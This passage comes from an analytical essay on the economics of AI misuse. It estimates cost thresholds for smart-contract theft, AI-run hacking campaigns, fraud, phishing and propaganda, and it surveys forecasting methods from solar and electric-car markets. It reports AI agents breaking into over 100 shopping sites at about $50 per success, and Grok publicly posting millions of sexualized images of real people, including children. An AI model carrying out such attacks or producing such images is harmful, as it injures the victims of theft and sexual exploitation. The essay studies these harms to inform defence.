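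The benchmark is more informative about the price of the attack itself. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, took $44.7 million at $0.37 per contract, which was 78% of GPT-5.5's total for 15% of the cost. A thief wants the lowest c/q, which may come from a cheap model that often fails. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) found a similar result on another set of contracts, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher than the larger Opus 4.6 at exploiting flaws (61.1% against 58.3%), though Opus was far better at finding them.

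The thefts that Huang and colleagues collected also allow a rough check on the 1/v assumption. The median theft was $49,000 and the mean $2.1 million. If the logarithms of the amounts follow a normal distribution, those two figures imply a standard deviation of about 2.7. Lowering the smallest worthwhile theft from $49,000 to $4,900 would then add only 60% more targets, whereas the 1/v assumption implies ten times as many. But thefts that were never worth committing can't appear in the records, and people probably report small ones less often, so the true number of small targets must be higher, though nobody has measured by how much.

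### Do attackers break even before defenders?

Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, calculate that attackers can profit from much smaller contracts than defenders can. In their model both sides scan new contracts with the same AI at a cost of c = $3 each. A share ρ of contracts, one in 1,000, has a flaw worth V dollars, and each side has an even chance of finding it first. An attacker keeps all of V. A defender reports the flaw and receives a bounty, typically a fraction b = 10% of V. Their expected profits per scan are

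attacker: ρV/2 − c, and defender: ρbV/2 − c.

The attacker breaks even at V = 2c/ρ = $6,000. The defender, who earns only a 10% bounty, breaks even at 2c/(bρ) = $60,000. The gap then widens, because one success on a $100,000 contract pays for 33,000 more scans by the attacker but only 3,300 by the defender. Gervais and Zhou conclude that closing the gap requires bounties close to the full value of the flaw or a tenfold drop in defenders' costs.

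The arithmetic is right, but it treats the defender as a bounty hunter. The contract's owner stands to lose all of V and can scan before release, when no attacker is competing. If the scan catches the flaw, it is worth paying for once ρV exceeds c, which happens when V reaches $3,000, half the attacker's threshold. The attacker therefore has an advantage in this model because defense is left to outsiders who earn only a small reward.

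Many owners don't scan, though, and some can no longer be reached. Xiao and colleagues got no reply from the developer of one flawed contract and found no way to contact the developer of the other. Flaws are also hard to repair. Only 153 of the 541 contracts in Huang and colleagues' collection let the owner change the code after release. GPT-5.5 scored 43.7% at exploiting flaws but produced a working repair for only 23.4% of those it tried to fix.

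### What raises the offender's costs

A defender who blocks more attempts lowers q. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) derives that attacks stop being profitable once the chance of blocking one exceeds 1 − c/b, where c is the cost of an attack and b here is the gain from a success. If an attack costs $1 and gains $100, the defender has to block more than 99% of attempts. If AI cuts the cost to 10 cents, the defender has to block more than 99.9%.

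That standard is demanding, but it treats every attempt separately, and in practice one caught message can expose a whole campaign. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models an attacker whose AI writes phishing messages as well as a skilled person. With nine messages, the attacker has an 84% chance of getting into an organisation unnoticed. A filter that catches only a quarter of messages cuts the best achievable chance to 28%, because the attacker must stop after two messages to avoid an alarm.

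Model safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, raise the cost of some crimes more than others. They did little to stop phishing in the 2024 experiment, because a fraudulent email and an honest one differ only in the sender's intentions. Monitoring customers and closing suspicious accounts also raises costs, but Musser (2023) found in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* that it adds little once open-weight models are available, because offenders will switch to one rather than pay more to evade monitoring. If a monitored model produces a usable message for 20 cents and an open-weight model does so for 25, monitoring can add at most 5 cents per message.

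Restricting access to a model can therefore delay a crossing until an open-weight model matches it. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release, and in May 2026 Cheng and colleagues expected models of similar ability to become widely available within 6 to 12 months, a period that has not yet ended. Defenders can use the delay to repair flaws. If they don't, a sudden jump in crime becomes more likely when the delay ends. Suppose an attack would cost $1,000 per success when a restricted model first makes it possible, and $100 a year later, when an open-weight model catches up. Without the restriction, criminals would have started gradually over the year, as the cost fell below each one's threshold. The restriction prevents that year of harm, but everyone whose threshold lies between $100 and $1,000 can then start on the day the open-weight model appears.

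Enforcement matters most when margins are thin. In the 2025 scan, each theft earned only $109, so a thief who counted being caught as a loss of $100,000 would have given up if the chance of punishment per theft were one in 900. With the scan 3.4 times cheaper, each theft earns $1,336, and the chance would have to be about one in 75. To keep deterring these thieves, police would have to catch them in twelve times as large a share of thefts.

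### Offenders who don't want money

Some offenders want to humiliate someone, spread a message or disrupt a country rather than make money, so the cash-out cost doesn't protect their victims. Herley notes that an attacker who wants a celebrity's password or a defaced website has succeeded on getting in. The gain in the formula is then whatever the act is worth to the offender, who usually spends mostly time on it. If AI cuts that time from an evening to a minute, harassment becomes possible for people who would not have stayed motivated for a whole evening. The main remaining deterrent is the fear of being caught, which may be small for an anonymous offender.

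Propagandists hire people to write, so their savings are easier to estimate. From reported pay and output at Russian operations, Musser put the average cost of a human-written social media post at 44 cents. A language model could write one for between 0.06 and 2.4 cents, but a person would normally review it first. The AI is then cheaper roughly when

α > 1/p,

where α is how many times faster a person can review a post than write one, and p is the share of the model's posts that are usable. If reviewing is four times faster, one usable post in four is enough to break even. The saving could reach 70% with a reliable model.

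The reviewer's time makes up most of the cost, so propagandists were probably past their economic threshold at 2023 prices, and cheaper tokens have saved them little since. A more reliable model saves them more, as with the invoices. Operators who want to flood a discussion and don't care about quality gain the most, because they can skip the review and pay about a cent. They still need fake accounts and a way to reach readers, which Musser notes may cost more than the writing.

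Cost has little effect on whether governments attack one another's infrastructure. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers an AI system that many financial firms share. Attacking it is profitable for a criminal only once enough firms depend on it, and better protection or a greater risk of being identified raises the number of firms needed. A state preparing to disrupt an enemy's economy might attack even without a profit. Past attacks on banks came mostly from criminals after easier targets, so they are a poor guide to the worst case.

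## Has harmful use of AI jumped as it became cheaper?

Some harmful uses of AI have jumped, but better models and easier access explain the jumps more than falling prices do. The best evidence for a cost threshold comes from AI-generated sexual images, which researchers counted before and after a change in price. The evidence is weaker for computer break-ins by AI agents. A security researcher has estimated the cost of a successful break-in, but nobody has counted them consistently over several years. The evidence is weakest for fraud, because the FBI first counted AI-related losses for 2025 and they were a small part of the total.

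### Child abuse images and videos

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds images of child sexual abuse online and works to remove them. It found 13 realistic AI-made videos of this abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Half-year figures in The Japan Times help date the increase. Analysts found two videos in the first half of 2024 and 1,286 in the first half of 2025. Subtracting these from the annual totals leaves 11 for the second half of 2024 and 2,157 for the second half of 2025. The count rose more than a hundredfold between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, then by another 68% in the second half of 2025.

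No other measure rose nearly as much. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* counts AI still images separately, The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives the number of reports containing AI material, and IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) gives the total for all abuse material.

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
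|---|---|---|---|
| AI videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265-fold |
| AI still images | about 7,000 | 4,586 | down by about a third |
| Reports containing AI material | 193 | 491 | 2.5-fold |
| All confirmed reports of abuse material | 291,730 | 312,030 | up 7% |

(The 2024 figure for still images is an estimate, based on the IWF's statement that images and videos together rose 14%.)

The number of people making this material probably grew much less than the number of videos. A British helpline for people worried about their own behaviour told the IWF that the number who mentioned using AI to make or view abuse images had doubled in a year. In the first half of 2025, analysts found about six videos on each page that contained AI material, so a few prolific offenders could account for much of the rise. The video count also depends on where analysts look.

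Price explains these figures poorly. Free image generators have been available to download since 2022, so stills could hardly get cheaper in 2025, yet their number fell that year and then rose again. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI stills in the first half of 2026, nearly three times the 2025 pace but less than twice the 2024 pace. Some offenders may have switched from stills to video in 2025, but that would not explain why the number of stills rose again.

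IWF analysts link the rise in videos to better video tools. Realistic AI video was only just appearing in 2024 and was common a year later. For an offender whose attempts had almost all failed, better tools would have sharply reduced the effort per usable video, even if the tools had always been free. In that sense the videos did cross an economic threshold, but they did so because the tools gained a new ability. The IWF campaigns for stricter AI regulation and has a reason to stress the most alarming figure, but that can't explain a 265-fold rise in items its analysts examined one by one.

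Children are also reporting more fake sexual images of themselves. A British removal service received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Not all of these images came from AI, and the rough doubling in the rate looks more like a fast climb than a jump.

### Grok and the nine days after New Year's Eve

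Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's company, which also owns the social network X. X users could ask Grok's public account to alter a photo, and it would post the result publicly. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before this and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, a fourteenfold rise.

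They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of those images were sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition and estimated just over three million, including about 23,000 of children. The estimate for children is based on 101 images in a random sample of 20,000, so chance alone could make it wrong by about 20% in either direction. For comparison, one of the largest websites for fake sexual videos hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023.

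This was a jump, but it didn't follow a fall in price. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) describes the image features on X as free from their introduction, with daily limits. Grok also had the basic ability earlier. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the technologies behind such images, cites a May 2025 news report that Grok would digitally undress women publicly on X. The quality of its edits may have improved between that report and the jump.

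On 31 December, millions of people learned that Grok would "nudify" photos. Grok posted each image publicly, so more users then found out. Granovetter's riot model, in which people join once enough others have, seems to describe this better than any model of cost. The images also took less effort to make and publish, which the price doesn't reflect. With earlier "nudifying" tools, a user had to find a website, often pay it, and then publish the result, whereas on X a user typed one sentence under a photo.

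Conger and colleagues report that X restricted image-making on the site to paying users on 8 January, which sharply reduced the number of images. This is the only case in the section where the price of a harmful use changed on a known date, with counts from before and after. Since the subscription cost only a few dollars a month, many users evidently thought these images were worth very little.

Two facts weaken that reading. First, a subscription leaves a payment record, so the paywall raised the expected penalty as well as the price. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that xAI had imposed the limit to keep anonymous users from abusing the tool. Second, the separate Grok app still made pictures for free, so users who stopped could have kept making them without paying, but they had lost the free option of posting them in front of the victim and the victim's followers.

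X then blocked all users, including subscribers, from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that people in minimal clothing appeared in about half of Grok's images on X around the end of December, but in fewer than 10% by 13–14 January. A paywall would cut the number of images without necessarily changing what they showed, so the drop in the share suggests that the new safeguards had an effect. The report also found that Grok's own website and app still produced much more explicit images than its X account.

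The surge lasted about two weeks. X changed the rules during that time, so we can't tell whether the surge would have sustained itself or faded as the novelty wore off.

### Break-ins by AI agents

On 25 September 2026 a Chinese-speaking hacker set AI agents to work on shopping websites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. By mid-October the agents had attacked more than 1,200 sites and broken into more than 100, including those of the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or roughly $50 per successful break-in, according to *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. The hacker gave only brief instructions at the start and did almost none of the work.

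These figures can be used in the formula for an offender's break-even point. Each attempt cost a little over $4 and about one in twelve succeeded, so the hacker needed to make about $50 from each breached site to break even, leaving aside the risk of punishment and the cost of turning stolen data into money. It is not known whether the hacker made that much. Reuters could not establish how much data left the sites, Deere saw no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information, and the SharkNinja site held only product support pages.

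Another gang may have done better. Gambit Security, an Israeli firm, documented a series of break-ins in September in which AI agents stole at least 600,000 credit card records from 25 companies, an average of at least 24,000 per company. If those break-ins also cost $50 each, the thieves could have covered the cost of the tokens by selling each record for a fifth of a cent. At a shop with only 25 records, they would have had to sell each one for $2. Cheaper tokens therefore matter for attacks on very small businesses but hardly at all for attacks on larger ones.

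Security companies described several such campaigns within a few months:

| Campaign | Reported | Organisations attacked | Broken into |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, an espionage campaign | late 2025 | about 30 | unclear |
| Russian-speaking extortionists | August 2026 | unclear | 7 |
| Credit card spree | September 2026 | unclear | 25 |
| Chinese-speaking hacker | October 2026 | over 1,200 | over 100 |
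| One campaign using the ARTEX tool | November 2026 | 292 | unclear |

The figures in the last column are hard to compare because they come from investigators with different ways of observing criminals' activity, and companies publicise their most striking finds. The apparent start of an exponential curve may therefore not reflect a real trend. Fagerland found the hacker by searching the web for copies of Cairn, an open-source AI platform, that users had accidentally left exposed. This turned up about two dozen malicious users from early October on. The same search in June might have found none or twenty, so the count doesn't show whether misuse rose.

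*AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) summarises a study by Check Point, an Israeli security company, that describes the ARTEX campaign. The attacker gave the agents only one set of instructions, and they produced more than 400,000 messages while working on the 292 targets. Many agents made mistakes, and ordinary good security was enough to protect most companies. The study also found that criminals often used Chinese models because they were cheaper to run.

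Check Point's regular reports are the closest thing to a time series. *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (Check Point Research, 2026) described only early signs of AI taking part in live attacks. Two months later, *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (Check Point Research, 2026) found that attacks run by AI had moved from state-sponsored experiments to ordinary criminals, some of whom used Anthropic's Claude Code for weeks at a time. By July the company wrote that AI had gone from assistant to operator. Check Point sells protection against these attacks, so its wording deserves some caution, but the order of events it describes is consistent with what others reported.

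Price alone does not seem to explain the change. If the cost of a given ability fell 5- to 13-fold in a year, as the better estimates suggest, the hacker's $50 break-in would have cost between $250 and $650 in autumn 2025. That price would have ruled out attacks on many small shops, but not on Deere. If AI agents had been able to run such attacks unaided in 2025, criminals would have had good reason to pay for attacks on large companies. They mostly did not do so until 2026, which suggests that the agents weren't yet good enough.

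Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, gives the same explanation in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026). She says the attacks are spreading mainly because the tools have "gotten meaningfully better" at writing code and acting on their own. Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois stresses that agents cost a fraction of what human attackers do. Both explanations can be true, since a better agent also costs less per break-in, but only Ji's accounts for the timing.

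Weaker safeguards probably played a smaller part. Criminals can use open-weight models to avoid the refusals built into commercial ones, and the Chinese-speaking hacker appears to have used DeepSeek, which is open-weight, alongside Claude Code. But that means the hacker apparently also used a commercial American model, and its safeguards didn't stop the campaign. Safeguards also hindered one defender, Hugging Face. When an AI agent attacked the software company in July, a closed model refused to help, and the company had to switch to an open-weight one.

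Official figures can't yet confirm a jump in harmful use of AI. The FBI's complaint centre attributed $435 million of reported losses in 2025 to data breaches at organisations, but most of the campaigns in the table happened after that year. On its usual schedule, the FBI will publish its 2026 figures in spring 2027. teiss' *When AI becomes the attacker* cautions that it would be inaccurate to say AI drives most attacks worldwide, even though AI agents did most of the work in some.

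### Have thefts from smart contracts risen?

Smart contracts should be a clearer test than company websites, because every theft is public and has an exact date and amount. In the simulated scan of late 2025, a thief's profit was close to zero, so real thefts from small contracts should have risen soon afterwards as costs fell.

Annual totals of money stolen would not reveal a rise in small thefts, so an observer would have to count them separately. If the 200 past thefts in Huang and colleagues' benchmark follow a log-normal distribution with the same median and mean, the largest 1% account for about two-thirds of the money. Adding 1,000 thefts of $5,000 each would multiply the number of thefts by six but raise the total stolen by a little more than 1%.

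Thefts from old smart contracts would be especially informative. Most owners can't change a contract's code after release, so a flaw in a contract from 2021 has probably been there from the start. If thieves suddenly emptied many such contracts, the most likely reason would be that searching them had become cheaper or more effective. Thefts from new contracts could rise just because people were releasing more contracts.

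A rise in small thefts is plausible, but there is too little evidence to confirm it. In late 2025 an attacker evidently thought it worthwhile to take about $1,000 from one of the contracts in the scan, but nobody knows whether they used AI. The theft collections behind the 2026 benchmarks can't show whether small or old contracts have been robbed more since then, because researchers chose the cases to test models, not to count crimes. One of the hackers Fagerland watched did tell AI agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange, though an exchange is a company with staff who can intervene.

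### Fraud

Americans reported $20.877 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. For the first time, the FBI counted complaints that referred to AI. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports 22,364 such complaints and $893 million in losses, about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all reported losses.

One year of data is not enough to tell whether AI-related fraud jumped, but we can check whether it could have caused the rise in total losses. Losses grew by about $4.3 billion. If all AI-related fraud was new in 2025 and would not have happened without AI, it explains about a fifth of that growth, and losses would still have risen 21% without it. For AI to explain all of the growth, actual AI-related losses would have to be nearly five times what the FBI counted.

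iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI acknowledges the true figure could be higher than the count. Victims fill in the complaints, and few of them can tell whether a person or a machine wrote the messages they received. The count could also be too high. Investment scams account for $632 million of the $893 million, and victims of a fake trading scheme that advertises an "AI" system might mention AI even if the fraudster never used any.

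The average loss in AI-related complaints was about $40,000, twice the average in other complaints. This doesn't show that AI makes fraud more lucrative, because investment scams make up most of the AI losses and cost their victims nearly $118,000 on average whatever the method.

The longer record is also hard to reconcile with a cost threshold. Reported losses rose from about $4 billion in 2020 to about $10 billion in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and have grown more slowly since. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives 1,008,597 complaints for 2025 against 859,532 the year before, a 17% increase, so most of that year's growth in losses came from more people reporting them. Some of these people may have been victims who would not have reported in earlier years. Impersonation of government officials, where a cloned voice should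 be particularly useful, accounted for under 4% of losses.

None of this rules out that AI has made fraud cheaper. Fraudsters may have pocketed the savings without finding many new victims.

### The phishing wave that did not show up

Phishing was the predicted harm with the strongest case for a jump. By 2024, AI had made personalized phishing emails about a hundred times cheaper to write, and recipients were no less likely to click on them. If the cost of writing had been the main thing holding criminals back, reports of phishing should have risen sharply.

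The FBI received 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). These were still the most common type of complaint, but their number fell slightly from roughly 193,000 in 2024, while total complaints rose by 17%.

The count may miss part of the change. Victims who never notice that an email was fake will report the stolen money under another heading, and better emails would make this more common. Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment, cost $3 billion in 2025, and convincing messages presumably help criminals do this. But a hundredfold fall in the cost of a personalized email should still have caused a visible rise in complaints, and such a rise is hard to find.

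Writing emails was probably never the main limit on email scams. Ordinary spam was already almost free, and cheaper emails don't give scammers more money mules to move what they steal. Filters still catch AI-written campaigns once a few recipients report them.

Political propaganda is similar. AI-written text did not flood the 2024 elections as many people expected, even though, by Musser's estimates, propagandists had probably passed their economic threshold by 2023. Writing may be a small part of their costs. If a post that anyone sees costs $5 in total, including accounts, moderation losses and the work of reaching readers, then saving the 44 cents paid to a human writer cuts that cost by less than 9%. The 2024 elections are weaker evidence about later ones, because models have since improved and can make convincing video as well as text.

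Grok's images, by contrast, reached people easily because the chatbot posted them on a network that already had hundreds of millions of users, often under the victim's photo. The people who asked for them didn't need fake accounts, an audience or any way to get paid.

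## Can a threshold be found before it is crossed?

Forecasters expected a wave of AI-written phishing that has not arrived, while the flood of Grok images took only days. To improve their forecasts, they can extrapolate the cost to a break-even point, watch which users adopt first, look for statistical signs that the old practice is becoming less stable, or test directly whether the technology earns more than it costs. How well each method works depends largely on how fast the cost is falling.

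### Extrapolating the cost

If a technology costs c₀ today and its cost falls at a continuous rate g, it reaches a break-even cost c* after

t = ln(c₀ / c*) / g years.

Forecasters usually know c₀ much better than c*. If the highest plausible value of c* is k times the lowest, the date is uncertain by

ln(k) / g years.

| Fall in cost | Uncertainty in the date if k = 2 | Uncertainty in the date if k = 10 |
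|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 6.6 years | 22 years |
| 30% a year | 1.9 years | 6.5 years |
| Tenfold a year | 3.6 months | 1 year |

A forecaster who knows the break-even cost only to within a factor of ten can say almost nothing useful about when a technology that gets 10% cheaper each year will reach it. If the cost falls tenfold a year, the same uncertainty leaves a range of only one year. But faster declines also leave less time to act. The k = 2 column shows how long a cost takes to fall from twice the break-even level to break-even. This takes more than six years in the first row and less than four months in the last, which is too little time to pass most laws.

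As before, g is the rate at which the full cost per accepted result falls. Even free tokens would not make AI cheaper than the clerk for the invoices, so a forecaster would have to predict the AI's success rate instead.

The rate can also change. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how much this matters on the price histories of 53 technologies. They pretended to stand at a past date, extrapolated the average price change over the previous five years and compared the result with what happened, more than 6,000 times. Their model treats the logarithm of the price as a random walk with a steady drift, so a surprise in one year shifts every later price. The squared error of a forecast τ years ahead grows roughly in proportion to

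τ + τ²/m,

where m is the number of past yearly changes the forecaster used. The first term comes from future surprises and the second from misjudging the trend.

Researchers have tracked the fixed-quality price of AI for only a few years. A five-year forecast based on three yearly changes has more than twice the squared error of one based on 33, the number Farmer and Lafond had for solar panels. They also found that technologies that improve faster do so less predictably, so a fast decline in cost improves precision less than the table suggests.

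The price a new technology has to beat can change too. Farmer and Lafond show that the price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. If the competing price varies this much, the break-even date for a technology that gets 10% cheaper each year could move by ten years. To account for this, they model both prices as random and calculate the probability that one is below the other in a given year. Wages are much steadier than fuel prices, so the price to beat should be easier to predict for AI than for solar.

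### How the solar forecasts fared

EPIA, the European solar industry's association, forecast in *Solar Photovoltaics Competing in the Energy Sector* (2011) that the price of a complete system would fall by 36% to 51% between 2010 and 2020. On that basis, solar would become competitive for commercial buildings in Italy in 2013, for German homes in 2017 and for British homes in 2019.

Berkeley Lab's *The installed price of solar photovoltaic systems in the U.S* (2012) found that the median price of complete home and commercial systems fell by 11% to 14% in 2011. Panels alone fell much faster, by roughly 30% at retail that year. The often-repeated claim that prices fell within about a year by as much as EPIA had forecast for ten years is therefore wrong for complete systems in the United States, and probably comes from confusing them with panels. EPIA's forecast was still too cautious, since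 at the American pace systems would have reached the lower end of its ten-year range in three to four years.

German rooftop solar reached grid parity around 2012 by the usual measure, which compares the cost of solar power with the household tariff. That was five years before EPIA's date, partly because EPIA defined parity differently. EPIA compared a system's lifetime cost with its owner's lifetime savings and earnings, including earnings from surplus power, which usually sells for less than the tariff.

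EPIA also underestimated sales. It assumed that the world would have 345 GW of panels by 2020, about half the real figure. If each doubling of sales cut panel prices by 20%, as EPIA assumed, the real growth would have lowered prices by about 61% instead of 50%. Faster sales therefore explain only a small part of the error.

Farmer and Lafond published a forecast with error bars. Panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and the model's central path fell by about 10% a year. They gave a probability of roughly 5% that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. From that figure and the error formula, the central forecast for 2024 works out at 27 cents, with a standard error of a factor of about 2.2 either way. Pakistani buyers were paying 10 cents by mid-2024, or about 7 cents in 2013 dollars. The model implies about a 5% chance of a price that low, so the real price was near the edge of the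 range but inside it. (Chinese factories were selling at a loss or close to it by then, which a model of long-term trends can't anticipate.)

Forecasts of when a price will cross a threshold also have wide error bars. If solar were expected to take another ten years to reach a known break-even price, the standard error of that date would be about seven years.

Forecasters can also extrapolate along an experience curve, which uses total output in place of time. For solar panels this made almost no difference. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) applied both methods and got yearly changes of −0.1209 and −0.1213 in the logarithm of the price. The paper explains that the methods agree because output grew at a steady percentage rate. They would disagree if adoption jumped, because the burst of sales would speed up the fall in cost and only the experience curve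 would reflect it.

Expert judgment has been no more reliable in the energy industry. Farmer and Lafond report that forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

### Watching who adopts first

Users with the most expensive alternative tend to adopt first, and the delay before others follow shows how fast the full cost is falling. If one group's alternative costs w₁ and another's costs w₂, the second group adopts later by

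ln(w₁ / w₂) / g years.

Suppose firms that pay $20 to process an invoice switch to AI in January 2027, and firms that pay $10 switch in July 2028. The full cost of using AI has then halved in a year and a half, a fall of 37% a year. If it keeps falling at that rate, firms that pay $5 should switch around January 2030. The forecaster doesn't need to measure the cost of checking or staff training, because the dates when firms switched already reflect it.

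The same reasoning gives the spread of thresholds, s. In David's model with a normal distribution, each level of adoption corresponds to a point on the bell curve, and the distance between two points equals the fall in log cost divided by s. If adoption rises from 1% to 5% while the cost halves, s is about 1, and the cost has to fall by another four-fifths before half of potential users have adopted.

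Extrapolating along the bell curve can be unreliable, as it was for electric cars in Britain. Their share of new car sales rose from 0.7% in 2019 to 16.5% in 2023, according to Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025), in *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*. If the share had kept moving along the curve at the same pace, it would have reached about 27% in 2024, but it reached only a little over 18%. Early buyers are not a random sample, and drivers who can charge a car at home face fewer obstacles than those who park on the street.

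A country can also serve as the lead market. The National's *Why electric car adoption is set to accelerate in some countries* (2023) reported that sales in countries past a supposed tipping point had grown by a median of 55% in a year. But countries count as past that point only if their sales were already strong, so the figure can't show that reaching it causes growth. Growth slowed in Norway, the earliest adopter, after electric cars reached 80% of new sales. Other countries may also reach a point where the remaining buyers hold out, though not necessarily at 80%.

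Lead markets also influence the countries that follow them. In *Evidence for a global electric vehicle tipping point*, Lam and Mercure (2022) simulated what happens if lead markets adopt policies that end sales of new petrol cars by 2035. Mid-range electric cars then cost no more than petrol cars by 2025 or 2026 in Europe and the United States, rather than around 2030 without the bans. In China and India, the date moves from about 2025 to 2023. Forecasts based on past delays between countries would miss this effect, because the date in follower countries depends partly on future policy in the lead markets.

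The lead market for legitimate AI use is programming, where wages are high and automated tests make checking cheap. The next tasks should be those that software can also check but where workers earn less. The warning could be only 7 to 12 months for a task that costs a fifth as much when people do it, if computing is AI's whole cost and its price falls 5- to 13-fold a year. If people have to check the output, the delay could be many years.

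Thefts from smart contracts could likewise give early warning of misuse. A rise in thefts from small contracts would be a reason to expect AI agents to try small targets elsewhere, but a weak reason to expect them to succeed, because cashing out is harder with those targets.

### Slower recovery from shocks

The first two methods assume users decide independently. When each adoption encourages more, the market may show signs that a tipping point is near. Global Tipping Points' *Predicting tipping points* (2023), part of an assessment led from the University of Exeter, illustrates this with a forest. A healthy forest recovers quickly from a drought, but each recovery takes longer as the processes that restore it weaken.

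Let x be the distance between a system and its usual state. A simple model of recovery is

x(t+1) = α x(t) + random shock,

where α is the share of a disturbance that survives into the next period. If α is 0.5 and a period is one day, half of any disturbance is gone after a day. If α is 0.95, that takes nearly two weeks. Because α links each day's value to the next, researchers can estimate it as the autocorrelation, the correlation between one day's data and the previous day's. The variance of x is the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − α², so it is about eight times as high at 0.95 as at 0.5. Slower recovery, rising autocorrelation and rising variance are therefore three ways to observe the same change, and researchers call them early-warning signals.

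In the earlier model where adopters attract adopters, α is the number of further adopters one extra adopter brings in. With s = 1 and b = 3, α is 0.53 when 10% of users have adopted, 0.84 at 20% and 0.95 at 25%. It reaches 1 at the tipping point, about 27%. An observer who could measure how long disturbances last would see them lengthen well before the jump.

A threshold without feedback gives no such signal. If each firm only compares the AI's cost with its clerk's, one firm's switch does not lead others to switch, and α is zero at every cost. Firms' thresholds could still be close enough together for total use to jump within a month, but a disturbance the day before the jump would fade as quickly as one five years earlier.

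Worse, variance can rise without feedback and produce a false alarm. With s = 1, a temporary 10% swing in cost moves adoption by about a quarter of a percentage point when 1% of users have adopted, and by about 3.5 points when 30% have. The fluctuations have grown thirteenfold, although no tipping point exists.

### Adverts for electric cars

Boulton and colleagues looked for these signals in views of adverts on Auto Trader, Britain's largest site for buying and selling cars. For each day from the start of 2018 to July 2023, they calculated the share of views that went to fully electric cars. About 94% of the adverts were for used cars.

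Five events caused sharp spikes in interest. In February 2020, the government announced a ban on new petrol cars from 2035, and that November it moved the ban forward to 2030. A fuel shortage followed in September 2021, and fuel prices spiked in March and June 2022. The time it took for three-quarters of a spike to fade grew more than sixfold between November 2020 and June 2022.

They also calculated autocorrelation and variance over a moving two-year window, after removing the long-term trend. On a scale where 1 means a constant rise and 0 no trend, autocorrelation scored 0.76 and variance 0.89. To see whether chance could produce trends this strong, they shuffled the data 10,000 times and repeated the calculation. Only 1.6% of the shuffled series had as strong a trend in autocorrelation, and fewer than 0.1% had one in variance. When they split the adverts by price, most of the trends were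 not statistically significant.

Electric cars' share of views began to climb abruptly in December 2022 among cars priced from £10,000 to £20,000. Boulton and colleagues suggest that these price ranges may have passed a tipping point. But they also describe a simpler cause. From March 2023, cars from a surge of new sales in 2020 came off their three-year leases, the supply of used electric cars rose and prices fell sharply. Some three-year-old models then cost no more than petrol equivalents. Falling prices can explain most of the climb without feedback, but not its first three months, before the leases began to end.

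In the published referee reports, Lennart Baumgärtner objected that the first draft never defined a tipping point for a market, and that five recovery times without error bars could not establish a trend. One spike also affects every two-year window that contains it, which could explain the sudden rises in the signals. Gianluca Grimalda wrote that it would take "a big leap of faith" to expect a switch to electric cars on this evidence. Grimalda added that any share of electric cars could be stable in a standard market model, so a tipping point requires some further mechanism.

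Boulton and colleagues responded by defining a tipping point as the level of adoption at which one more adopter eventually leads most of the rest to adopt. They conceded that they couldn't judge the significance of the recovery times. They kept the shuffling test, explaining that it destroys the memory in the data to show which trends chance alone produces.

That answer doesn't fully meet the objection. Shuffling shows how a series with no memory would behave, but interest in electric cars presumably had some memory from the beginning. Shuffling also scatters the spikes, three of which came within nine months of each other. A fairer test would simulate a market with constant memory and the same five spikes. Interest may also have faded more slowly in 2022 because the cause lasted longer, since fuel can stay expensive for weeks while a policy announcement is news for only a few days.

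### Whole car markets

Global Tipping Points' *Resilience change prior to the EV transition tipping point* (2023) applied the method to the market share of petrol and diesel cars from 2009 to 2019, just before sales of electric cars and plug-in hybrids surged in several countries. Autocorrelation and variance rose before the surge in Britain, France and China. In Germany, where sales also surged, the change in autocorrelation was unconvincing. In the United States, where sales did not surge, there was no warning signal.

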